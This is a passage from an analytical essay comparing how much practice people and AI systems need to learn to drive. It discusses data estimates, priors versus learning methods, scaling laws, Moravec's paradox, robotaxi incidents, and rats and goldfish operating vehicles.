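| Data over 16,000 waking hours | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes |
| Large text collection | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Child's data divided by text | 57 | 1.1 |

LeCun's statement in Paris is thus more accurate than his slides. But "as much data" is imprecise, since the amount depends heavily on where one measures it. One commenter on the post cites a 2024 paper's estimate that all the senses together take in a billion bits a second, about 80 times the corrected figure for the eyes. Much of what reaches the eyes is also repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next.

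Patel accepts that the senses should count, but thinks they add far less. He estimates the total from birth to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still a small fraction of a model's training data. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years would be about 260 for every waking second, so he must be assuming that the brain keeps only a tiny part of what the eyes send it. He does not explain how he got the figure.

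His better argument is that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same observation about people who are both blind and deaf, and estimates from memory that sight and hearing provide more than 99.5% of the data the senses send to the brain. If people can lose nearly all of that data and still learn to reason, its quantity can't be what makes them intelligent. LeCun answers that blind children learn through touch, but on Byrnes's estimate touch carries far less data than sight, so this answer is inconsistent with the claim about quantity.

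The argument is much weaker for driving. A blind person can become an excellent lawyer but can't drive an ordinary car, so years of seeing are part of what prepares a teenager to drive. Leaving out visual experience may be fair when we compare people and machines on exams, but it would be unfair for driving.

Patel also argues that models need far too much practice even after their general training. He says developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new professional skill, and that a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. These exercises are the closest equivalent to a teenager's driving lessons, since in both cases the learner already has a general education and is practising something specific. Patel doesn't say how many practice tasks any particular skill takes,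 so there is no ratio for law or accounting to compare with those for driving.

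## Why do people learn to drive from so little practice?

People may learn to drive with less practice than machines because their learning method gets more out of each hour than any current algorithm, or because they know more when they start and have less left to learn. If prior knowledge explains the difference, broader training and larger models might close most of the gap with existing methods, but if the learning method does, researchers still have something important to discover. Both explanations could be partly true, so the dispute is about how much each contributes.

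### Intelligence as learning efficiency

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a definition that keeps the two explanations apart. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks depart from that experience. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

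intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

| Term | Meaning | In the case of driving |
|---|---|---|
| ω | How much we value the task | High, if we care about what people do |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as success | Passing the practical test, for example |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the learner to that level | One learner's lessons, with the instructor's feedback |
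| p(C) | The probability of that course of training | Lower totals for learners who often fail |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1 | How much the test demands beyond what worked in lessons |
| P | Priors, from 0 to 1 | How much of the skill the learner brings to the first lesson |
| E | Experience | How much relevant new information the lessons supply |

The sum Σ covers every curriculum that leads to success. Chollet measures the last three terms in information, not hours. He considers the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough, and P is the share of that program that the learner's starting state supplies.

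Suppose the shortest program for driving were 1,000 bits long. A teenager who arrives with 900 of those bits and gets the other 100 from lessons has P = 0.9 and E = 0.1. A machine that starts with nothing and absorbs everything the first time has P = 0 and E = 1. The sum is 1 in both cases, so if GD is also equal, the formula rates the two learners as equally intelligent, even though the machine needed ten times as much information from its lessons. A machine that also starts with nothing but must see each piece of information 20 times to retain it has E = 20, so its score is one-twentieth of theirs. The formula therefore gives a lower score to a learner that needs more repetition, but not to one that only starts with less knowledge.

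An hour on an empty motorway adds almost nothing to E for a system that has already mastered empty motorways, so most of Tesla's 10 billion miles would add little to E.

Nobody can work out the length of the shortest possible driving program, so Chollet treats the formula as a guide to what a comparison should control for. He recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same range of tasks, start with similar knowledge and reach the same level of skill. A robotaxi and a teenager with 20 hours of practice fail all three conditions. The robotaxi can learn only to drive, it started without the knowledge people gain in childhood, and it has become a much safer driver than the teenager.

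Chollet's account also makes it hard to separate method from knowledge. In the theory he adopts, people are born with a rough sense of number and space, and with the expectation that objects move as connected wholes and don't vanish, and that some things act on goals. He wants a test to control for these priors. But people are also born with strategies for learning, which he counts as intelligence itself. An evolutionary head start could therefore support either explanation, knowledge or method, depending on what evolution supplied.

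One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency covers everything people mean by the word, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful.

### Taking knowledge away from people

Removing some of people's prior knowledge can show how much it matters. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game so that familiar sights no longer helped, but kept the layout, goal and shortest route the same in nearly every version. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without being told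 the goal.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hide which surfaces the player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as enemies that resemble coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
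| As with the background patterns, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which objects are real | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues disappear together | about 20 | about 40 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. With all the visual cues gone, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute average probably leaves out the people who found the game hardest.

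The drop in performance might have come from the redrawn games being visually harder, rather than from the missing knowledge. To check, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. The program started with no knowledge of ladders or keys, and hiding what these objects were made no significant difference to its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in bias towards visual similarity.

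These results strongly support the view that prior knowledge makes people fast, but they also show its limits. On an early version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs and the program about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. In the larger game, hiding every visual cue slowed people by a factor of about 11, to 20 minutes. At the same rate of inputs, that comes to about 60,000, still some 65 times fewer than the program needed for an easier game. The remaining advantage comes either from a better method or from knowledge that the researchers left in place. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves left and that games have goals. When the researchers also removed the first two, they struggled themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

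The order in which cues matter also resembles the order in which babies acquire them. Infants seem to have a notion of objects at about two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and can quickly recognise particular objects at 18 to 24 months. According to research that Dubey and colleagues cite, children can distinguish a walkable step from a cliff only at about 18 months. LeCun is therefore comparing a car that must drive off cliffs 10,000 times with a teenager who has understood cliffs for some 15 years.

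Knowledge of this kind helps only when it matches the situation. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed hidden rewards along the way. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Human assumptions rarely fail like this on roads, because people designed roads for other people.

### Giving knowledge to machines

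Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They gave a program called EMPA the kind of knowledge people have and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They drew every object as a plain coloured block so that neither the program nor the people could guess from appearances.

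EMPA starts with the general assumptions that objects of the same colour behave alike, things affect each other only by touching, some objects chase or flee, and a game ends when the number of some type of object reaches zero. It has to learn the rules of each particular game. With ten types of object, more than 10<sup>37</sup> sets of rules are possible, and EMPA searches for the set that best explains its observations. It plans routes to objects whose effects it has not yet observed, touches them, updates its rules and then plans how to win.

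Tsividis and colleagues scored each player by multiplying the share of a game's levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. In a game called Bait, EMPA and the median person both finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so each scored at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN, a standard deep-learning agent without such assumptions, finished two levels in 250,000 steps and scored 0.4 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, which is about 1,600 times lower.

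Across the 90 games, EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 and outperformed them on roughly two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA needed only a handful of encounters.

EMPA's success depended on both its assumptions about objects and its methods of exploring and planning. When the researchers kept those assumptions but replaced its purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, it failed dramatically at many games. Removing several of its planning techniques also hurt its performance badly. The experiment therefore only partly supports a commenter on a LessWrong post about learning efficiency, who cites this result as evidence that much of the human advantage lies in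 priors and not in the learning algorithm.

The researchers also made EMPA's task easier than a driver's. They gave it a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and they wrote the games in the same language it uses to state its rules. They say it is still unknown whether the approach would work where the world matches the program's assumptions less closely. No one has a comparable list of rules for a junction with a cyclist, a delivery van and a child on the pavement.

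Researchers have also improved the learning method without adding prior knowledge. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts each game from scratch and learns a model of how the game responds to its actions. It uses this model to look ahead before each move. It also reinterprets old experience as the model improves, so it can learn from the same minute of play more than once.

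The main test allows 100,000 steps of play in each of 26 Atari games, about two hours per game. On a scale where the human score is 1, EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and an average of 2.43. According to Tsividis and colleagues, earlier systems without a learned model needed tens or even hundreds of hours to become as competent as people do in minutes. EfficientZero V2 learned far more from each hour than those systems did and started with no more knowledge of the game, so a better learning method can greatly reduce the practice needed.

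But the average hides large failures. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, mostly those that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards. In Demon Attack it scored about 23,000 points against 2,000 for people, but in Private Eye it scored 100 against roughly 70,000. Private Eye requires a long search with few rewards, where knowing what clues and doors are for should help most. Driving resembles both types of game. Keeping to a lane gives constant feedback, but serious crashes are too rare for a learner to learn from repeated experience of them.

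### The case for priors, world models and size

Samuel Knoche argues in a 2026 LessWrong post that most of the apparent gap between people and machines disappears when you consider that a teenager is "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". In machine learning, pretraining is the long, general stage of a model's training, and fine-tuning is the short, specific stage that follows. Comparing a teenager's fine-tuning with the entire training of a network that starts from scratch makes the network look much slower to learn.

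Knoche cites as evidence that language models learn quickly once they have a rich base. A large model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use it correctly straight away. GPT-6 Astra similarly went from completing half the DrivingBench course on its first attempt to all of it on its second, though this is much less impressive.

He also thinks the brain uses a world model, a learned simulation in which a person can try out actions before taking them. Developers rarely train language models this way, except in narrow cases such as practice conversations with simulated users. They rely mostly on real attempts at tasks. But a missing world model can't explain the driving gap, because Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside simulators built with such models, as Knoche points out.

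For cars, he puts most of the blame on the model's small size. The software that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) at half a byte each. The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 4,700 times larger than the largest model that fits in the car. Larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, so a model small enough to fit in a car needs more miles of driving data.

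Knoche acknowledges that equating synapses with parameters is a guess. The comparison also includes the whole brain, most of which is not devoted to driving. Knowing how much driving practice a much larger model needs would be more informative. Knoche thinks it about 60% likely that a system like EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

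Two years without a break is about 17,500 hours. That is roughly 260 times the 67 hours of practice that British learners used to average, but less than a fifth of the time a person spends awake before age 16. Learning to drive in that time would be remarkable if the system also had to learn to see, but the system would still have needed far more than a few dozen hours.

### Patel's replies

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel responds to the claim that evolution has already pretrained people by arguing that the human genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, only 1 to 2% of which codes for proteins, whereas a leading AI model takes up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, and the correct one makes his argument stronger. Each of the genome's roughly 3 billion letters is one of four, which takes two bits, so the total is about 0.75 gigabytes.

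The small size of the genome is a good argument against the idea that babies are born with something like a trained model in their heads. Chollet agrees that evolution can write only a little into the genome, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. But this isn't an argument against priors in general, since EMPA's assumptions were compact and still made an enormous difference. A teenager has also learned since birth most of what helps with driving, so the size of the genome doesn't limit that knowledge.

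Patel's argument about blind and deaf people addresses that childhood experience. It has little bearing on driving, which requires sight. But he adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading are just as intelligent, even though they take in far fewer than the 200 million words he allows for an ordinary childhood.

A harder problem for Knoche, which Patel also raises, is that even a model with a broad education needs a great deal of data to learn each new professional skill. If rich priors were all that mattered, a pretrained model should learn a new skill about as fast as a graduate does. Knoche's examples show that models can learn this quickly from the material in a single conversation, but developers have had much less success in making them keep a skill from so few examples. Patel's closest case to driving is remote control of robots. A person can learn to operate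 an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

### Could a bigger model make up the difference?

Patel's last reply concerns size. He accepts that larger models need less data, but says that, in a standard formula for language models, even an infinitely large one would need only about ten times less. The formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, is the Chinchilla scaling law:

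L = L<sub>0</sub> + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

L is the model's error in predicting text, and L<sub>0</sub> is a floor that no model can get below. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the last is the error due to limited data.

Training costs roughly N × D in computing. For a fixed budget, the error is lowest when the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can afford a data term (1 + β/α) times larger and still make the same total error. The data term shrinks as D<sup>β</sup> grows, so the model can manage with less data by a factor of

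(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original study, lists the constants. The saving is 8.5 times with the original values (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) and 7.1 times with the replication's values (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658). Patel's "~10" is therefore about right, but it is far smaller than the gap, which he puts at thousands to millions.

The calculation assumes that model size and training data affect the error separately, which is open to challenge. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with an alternative that couples the two. On one collection of training runs, the alternative's prediction error for models larger than those used to fit it was about a third of the Chinchilla law's. However, it did hardly better at the most distant extrapolations, and the calculation extrapolates even further, to an infinitely large model.

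Patel also assumes that the developer has balanced model size and data to save computing, and this assumption matters more for cars. If Knoche is right, it fails for a car's software, because the software's size is fixed while the company keeps adding miles. Suppose the size term has become nine times as large as the data term. Removing it would allow a data term ten times larger, and the saving would be 10<sup>1/β</sup>, or about 540 times with the replication's constants. The tenfold limit therefore doesn't apply to an undersized model.

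This saves Knoche's argument only if driving follows a law of the same form, which he only assumes. It also makes his argument easier to test, because a company could train a driving model far too big for any car, run it in a data centre, and see how many miles of driving it needs to match a model small enough to fit in one.

### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes avoids the argument about fair comparisons by allowing the machine a childhood's worth of experience. He imagines letting any general learning algorithm known to researchers spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, then giving it 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been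 doing.

This is a better argument than any ratio of hours because its conclusion, that something is missing, does not depend on how much data a child receives. Its claim that somebody would have done it is weaker. Companies want a car they can sell, and a huge model that learned quickly would be no use to them if it couldn't run on board or cost a fortune to train.

In reply, Knoche agrees that a few ideas are missing, especially for training a world model that a system can use and update as it goes along, but he expects them to resemble today's methods. He doubts that imitating childhood learning would be easier than Waymo's approach, partly because the resulting system would be too big for a car. Byrnes had anticipated objections about memory and computing requirements, and rejects both.

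The memory limit does not explain why nobody has demonstrated a large model that learns to drive from 30 hours of practice, because a research team doesn't need to fit its model into a production car. DrivingBench ran its models on distant servers, and a team could avoid the delays that caused by working in a simulator. A model that learned this quickly in a simulator would be famous even if no one could sell it. Cost may be a better explanation, since training a very large model on years of video and interaction is expensive.

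Byrnes and Knoche differ more in their forecasts than in their diagnoses. Byrnes expects a better method would let researchers train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics card. Knoche thinks this estimate is at least 1,000 times too low, because nearly all the known ways of learning from less data use more computing.

### Years of watching, then hours of practice

The closest thing to an attempt at Byrnes's experiment comes from a Meta team that included LeCun. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 1 million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict a compressed description of the missing parts rather than their exact pixels. The model could therefore learn where a moving object was heading without guessing the position of every leaf on a tree.

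They then froze this part of the model and trained a second part, on less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements, to predict what the camera would show after a given action. To do a task, the robot receives an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result resembles it. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data used this method to grasp unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere.

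Sixty-two hours of physical practice is close to a British learner driver's 67, so a model that has watched enough video can learn a useful skill from a human amount of practice. But a million hours of video is about 11 times as long as a person is awake before the age of 16, and the skill is much simpler than driving. A robot arm can pause between movements, nobody else is using the same space, and dropping an object does little harm. Raising the number of video clips from 2 million to 22 million also improved an earlier version's average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point.

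Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that Knoche describes, followed the same pattern in Minecraft. It learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised only inside that simulation, and then obtained diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps. It outperformed imitation-based systems that had used 100 times as much data. Its simulation was nearly as good when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

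These systems support the idea that a learner can get most of what it needs from watching, with practice mainly serving to connect its own actions to what it already expects. Teenagers are in a similar position after years in the passenger seat. But neither system meets Byrnes's challenge. V-JEPA 2 trained on video of a broad range of things and then learned a simple skill, while Dreamer 4 learned a complicated skill from thousands of hours of recordings of people performing it.

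### What result would decide it?

A decisive experiment would take a general learner of any size, built with known methods, and give it broad experience, including no more hours of driving footage than a child spends watching from the back seat. The learner would then practice driving for 30 to 70 hours and take the same practical test as people with the same number of hours, on roads where its mistakes have consequences.

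If the model passed, prior knowledge and size would be enough to explain the gap, and Byrnes would be wrong that no known method can do this. A single failure would mean much less, since the researchers might have chosen the wrong videos or too small a model. They would need to repeat the experiment with more and broader experience each time and record how many hours of driving the model then needs. If that number kept falling towards a learner's 67, the case for prior knowledge would grow stronger. If it levelled off at several thousand hours however much the model had seen beforehand, the gap would almost certainly be due to the method.

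Researchers could run an easier test with games by giving a current program like EfficientZero V2 the fully masked game that took people 20 minutes. If the program needed about as long, the human advantage in the ordinary version would have come from the cues that Dubey and colleagues removed. If people still finished many times sooner, their advantage would have to come from their learning method or the knowledge they could still use, and the researchers could then remove gravity and the familiar controls as well.

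## Is driving a sign of general intelligence or a bodily skill?

People who cite how slowly machines learn to drive as evidence against machine intelligence assume that driving draws on the same abilities as reasoning. If driving is mainly a bodily skill, like riding a bicycle, a machine could be very intelligent and still drive badly, or drive well without being intelligent.

### Moravec's paradox

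Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reproduces the passage and his explanation, which is that the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement have evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and evolution has had little time to improve it. On this account, people find reasoning hard because their brains are poor at it, so a machine need not be very good at it to match them.

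Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. He started with the retina, which reports on about a million regions of an image ten times a second. A robot needs a few hundred computer instructions for each of those 10 million detections, so matching the retina takes over a billion instructions a second. Scaling up by weight of nerve tissue, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, which he called a "risky extrapolation". Good personal computers at the time could manage about a billion.

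Moravec expected robots to improve as computers did, and thought the first broadly competent ones might arrive by 2010. Computers did become much faster, but those robots still don't exist, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle.

The age of a skill is not a complete explanation either. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly improved survival or reproduction. Communicating well was of little use to an animal whose companions communicated badly, but seeing and moving well always helped.

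Erdil also explains that the hard skills look easy because natural selection has made nearly everyone about equally good at them, and we judge difficulty by how far the best people outperform the rest. He suggests treating a wide gap among people with equal training as one sign that machines will master a task early. By this test, machines should master driving late, since most adults learn to do it adequately. He expects the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be hard to automate for similar reasons. But driverless taxis already carry passengers, and there are no robot plumbers, so a skill's evolutionary history is not enough to predict the order in which machines master skills.

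Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. He argues that nobody has taken a sample of tasks and measured how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss these, so the remaining tasks seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He adds that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012.

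This is a good objection to Moravec's paradox as a general law, but it is weaker against the contrast between driving and exams, because researchers have worked hard on both and still got very different results. That difference needs an explanation even if the wider pattern isn't real.

### Data, rare errors and time

One rival explanation is that machines could learn from the trillions of words people had already written. A worked legal argument records much of the reasoning a student must learn to produce, but video of a street doesn't record what the driver's hands and feet were doing, or why. Driving companies had to build fleets of cars to collect that information. Erdil also expects machines to master a task earlier when they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, which would help explain why robotaxis arrived before robot plumbers.

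Another explanation is that rare errors matter more in driving than on exams. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. At 20 mph, that is one crash in about 12,000 hours, or 44 million seconds. If a driver made one decision a second and every wrong decision caused a crash, they could make only one mistake in 44 million decisions to match that rate. Most driving mistakes do no harm, so the real standard is lower. But GPT-4 passed the bar exam comfortably while getting about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong.

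The history of self-driving fits this explanation well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing in 1987 about a vehicle that had driven itself on the autobahn near Munich at 90 km/h. According to Moravec, robot vehicles crossed entire countries mostly unaided in the 1990s. Vehicles could handle ordinary driving early on, but it took decades to make the remaining failures rare enough to remove the person from the driver's seat.

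Rare errors also make learning slow. A program that learns the board game Go can simulate the game perfectly and easily find out who won. A driving program learns in a simulator that only approximates the road, and its worst mistakes are too dangerous to make on real roads. Narayanan similarly suspects that AI cannot become as good at legal argument as at chess because it can't write millions of arguments and quickly learn which were good. Mathematics is closer to chess because a computer can check a formal proof, and models have advanced very fast there.

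Drivers must also act in real time. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to send a driving command in the car-park test, and a car at 50 km/h travels 68 metres in that time. A bar exam candidate can spend nearly two minutes on a question, and nothing changes in the meantime. The models also misread stationary cones, so delay was only part of their trouble.

These explanations are compatible with one another and with Moravec's, but they lead to different expectations. If evolution is the main reason, other physical skills should remain hard for machines for a long time, but if data is the main reason, a physical skill should become tractable once somebody pays to record enough examples of it.

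### Which conclusions follow?

People draw at least three different conclusions from the link between driving and general intelligence. These are easy to confuse because they all sound like "driving requires intelligence".

| Inference | Does it follow? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A generally intelligent machine could drive | Yes, with conditions | The machine has a driver's view of the road, working controls, fast enough responses and some practice |
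| A machine that drives is generally intelligent | No | Nothing narrower than general intelligence is enough for driving |
| A machine that cannot learn to drive quickly is not generally intelligent | Only on some views of intelligence | Fast learning is part of intelligence, and the machine starts with something like a teenager's experience and equipment |

Brooks defended the first inference in a blog post in May 2019. He argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car like a person, so self-driving is a "lower bound" on such intelligence. He accepted that a self-driving car need not be generally intelligent.

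The conditions of a driving test matter because plenty of intelligent people can't drive. A blind lawyer can't see the road, and a good driver who had to type each steering angle and wait five seconds for the car to respond would drive badly. A language model that fails under such conditions may still be generally intelligent. But if it can't learn to drive even with good cameras, quick controls and time to practise, it is hard to see how its intelligence is general.

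Brooks then used the inference to forecast when general intelligence would arrive. Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread onto roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks reasoned that if general intelligence includes the ability to drive, it must take at least as long to arrive. He thought it would take much longer, and considered 2099, an average of expert forecasts, wildly optimistic.

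This second step is weaker. A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over decades. Brooks answered that those early services would not be Level 5. But how fast the cars on the road are replaced depends on factories, regulators and money as well as on what the software can do. Urmson was also presumably imagining engineers working without help from a general AI. If general AI came first, it might solve driving soon afterwards, so his forecast sets no minimum on how long general AI will take.

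Driving well does not show general intelligence, because robotaxis have fewer injury crashes than the average person in the cities where they operate, yet cannot do anything else.

LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, so his argument is closest to the inference that slow learning shows a lack of intelligence. Someone who defines intelligence as the range of things a system can already do has no reason to accept that inference. Even under LeCun's definition, slow learning can have other causes. A person who gained sight at 30 after a lifetime of blindness would probably need far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive, and few people would call that person unintelligent.

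Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend physical tests differently. They say there is no agreed test for general AI, so what matters is what would convince people. Few were convinced when models passed the bar exam. Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning researchers will remain unconvinced until an AI successfully controls a robot in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time".

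Waymo's cars arguably meet that standard already, with 271 million driverless miles on public roads, yet nobody is convinced that they are generally intelligent. They lack breadth, which Tan and Jaiswal also ask for. Their ideal demonstration is a broad range of everyday tasks, and driving would be one of them.

They also answer the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics rather than intelligence. By that reasoning, they say, one could also exclude vision and language, until only abstract planning remained. Even planning a route requires knowing about the body that will follow it, because a path is useless to a robot that doesn't fit under the ceiling. This is a good reason not to treat driving as merely bodily, although a system can know the size of one particular car without knowing much else.

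### Rats and goldfish at the wheel

Animals offer a more direct test of whether controlling a vehicle takes general intelligence. The University of Richmond (2019) announced that the neuroscientist Kelly Lambert and her colleagues had taught rats to drive. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the car was a clear plastic food container on an aluminium plate with wheels, and its controls were three copper bars. When a rat put its paws on a bar, it completed an electrical circuit that moved the car left, right or straight ahead. The car stopped when the rat let go.

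Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills*, report that rats first learned to drive forwards and then to steer in more complicated patterns. Male rats whose housing had toys, ladders and wood chips learned to drive better than male rats in ordinary laboratory housing. Neither group had grown up around cars, so the difference came from general experience. This gives some support to the view that a varied childhood makes a teenager quicker to teach.

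Goldfish have managed something similar with a much smaller brain. Givon and colleagues first built the vehicle, a water tank on wheels. Liu, Givon and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle* that goldfish can operate it, and tested how they adapt when the steering changes. A camera above the tank tracks the fish. When the fish swims close to a wall and faces outwards, the vehicle moves in that direction, and when the fish faces inwards, it stops.

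The fish had to drive 2.5 metres across an enclosed arena to a pink board, where it received a food pellet. Each session had six trials of up to three minutes. To pass this stage, a fish had to perform well in three consecutive sessions, typically reaching the board in at least four of the six trials, with a path less than 15 degrees off course and under 4.5 metres long. Of the 12 fish in the main experiment, eight passed, one failed and three died during this stage. Each fish had at most 25 sessions, so those that passed needed no more than seven and a half hours of driving.

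Liu and colleagues then altered the steering so that the vehicle moved 45 degrees to the right of where the fish was heading. The fish learned to compensate over 15 sessions, and they kept compensating for a while after the steering returned to normal, as people do in comparable experiments. When the altered steering came back, the fish did better than the first time but improved more slowly at the start, which suggests that they adapt differently from mammals.

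According to Moravec, a goldfish's brain weighs about 0.1 grams, or 1/15,000 as much as a human brain. A goldfish therefore needs very little brain to steer an unfamiliar vehicle to a visible target and adjust when the controls are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol never got a Corolla past the first corner of a car park, though it can presumably answer questions about the highway code that a goldfish could not understand.

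The fish had an easier task in some ways. Its vehicle went roughly where it was already swimming, so it could steer largely with its ordinary movements, and it had no lane to follow. The rats' copper bars were less natural to use and more like a steering wheel. Neither animal had to share the road with anyone, which accounts for most of the difficulty of human driving. New human drivers learn to steer long before they can drive safely.

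### What ordinary traffic adds

Much of driving in traffic is predicting what other people will do. A ball rolling into the street may mean that a child is about to follow. In 2019 Brooks complained that Tesla's system seemed to ignore brake lights and turn signals and to judge other cars only by their position and motion. A driver who ignores turn signals learns that another car is turning only once the turn has begun.

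Drivers also face situations that no designer listed in advance, like a firefighter waving cars around a burning vehicle or a handwritten sign closing a lane. They handle these with knowledge that has nothing to do with cars, such as what firefighters do and who is entitled to close a road.

Robotaxis have had trouble with such situations. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 of its cars after some drove into gates and chains. That autumn federal regulators began investigating Waymo after one of its taxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district counted around 20 similar cases. Waymo recalled its software again in December, but the district reported further cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

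These failures are weaker evidence about general intelligence than they might seem. A thin chain across a driveway is a perception problem because it is hard to see. The rule about school buses is in every American driver's handbook, and human drivers break it very often. It is unusual, though, that a company with one of the most advanced driving systems in the world needed several attempts to teach its cars a rule that a learner can read in a minute.

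A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo taxis stopped in the road, some of them blocking junctions. The company said its cars normally treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and had crossed thousands of dead signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for confirmation to remote workers, and so many requests came in at once that the answers were slow. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

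The cars' software included the rule for a dark signal, but when a whole district lost power, its confidence was too low to apply the rule without help. A person who has seen one power cut understands why all the lights are out and doesn't need an explanation at the next junction. The cars also tended to fail together because they all ran the same software. Human drivers make many bad decisions during a blackout, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver.

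Unusual events affect crash rates only if they are frequent or dangerous. A self-driving car that stops whenever it cannot interpret a situation can have an excellent safety record even if it can interpret very little of what is happening around it.

### Do more intelligent people drive better?

If driving depended heavily on general intelligence, people who do well on intelligence tests should also drive better. These tests are based on correlations between abilities. As François Chollet explains in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, people who are good at mathematics also tend to write better essays. Psychologists call the factor that accounts for these correlations *g*. The question is how strongly driving skill correlates with these other abilities.

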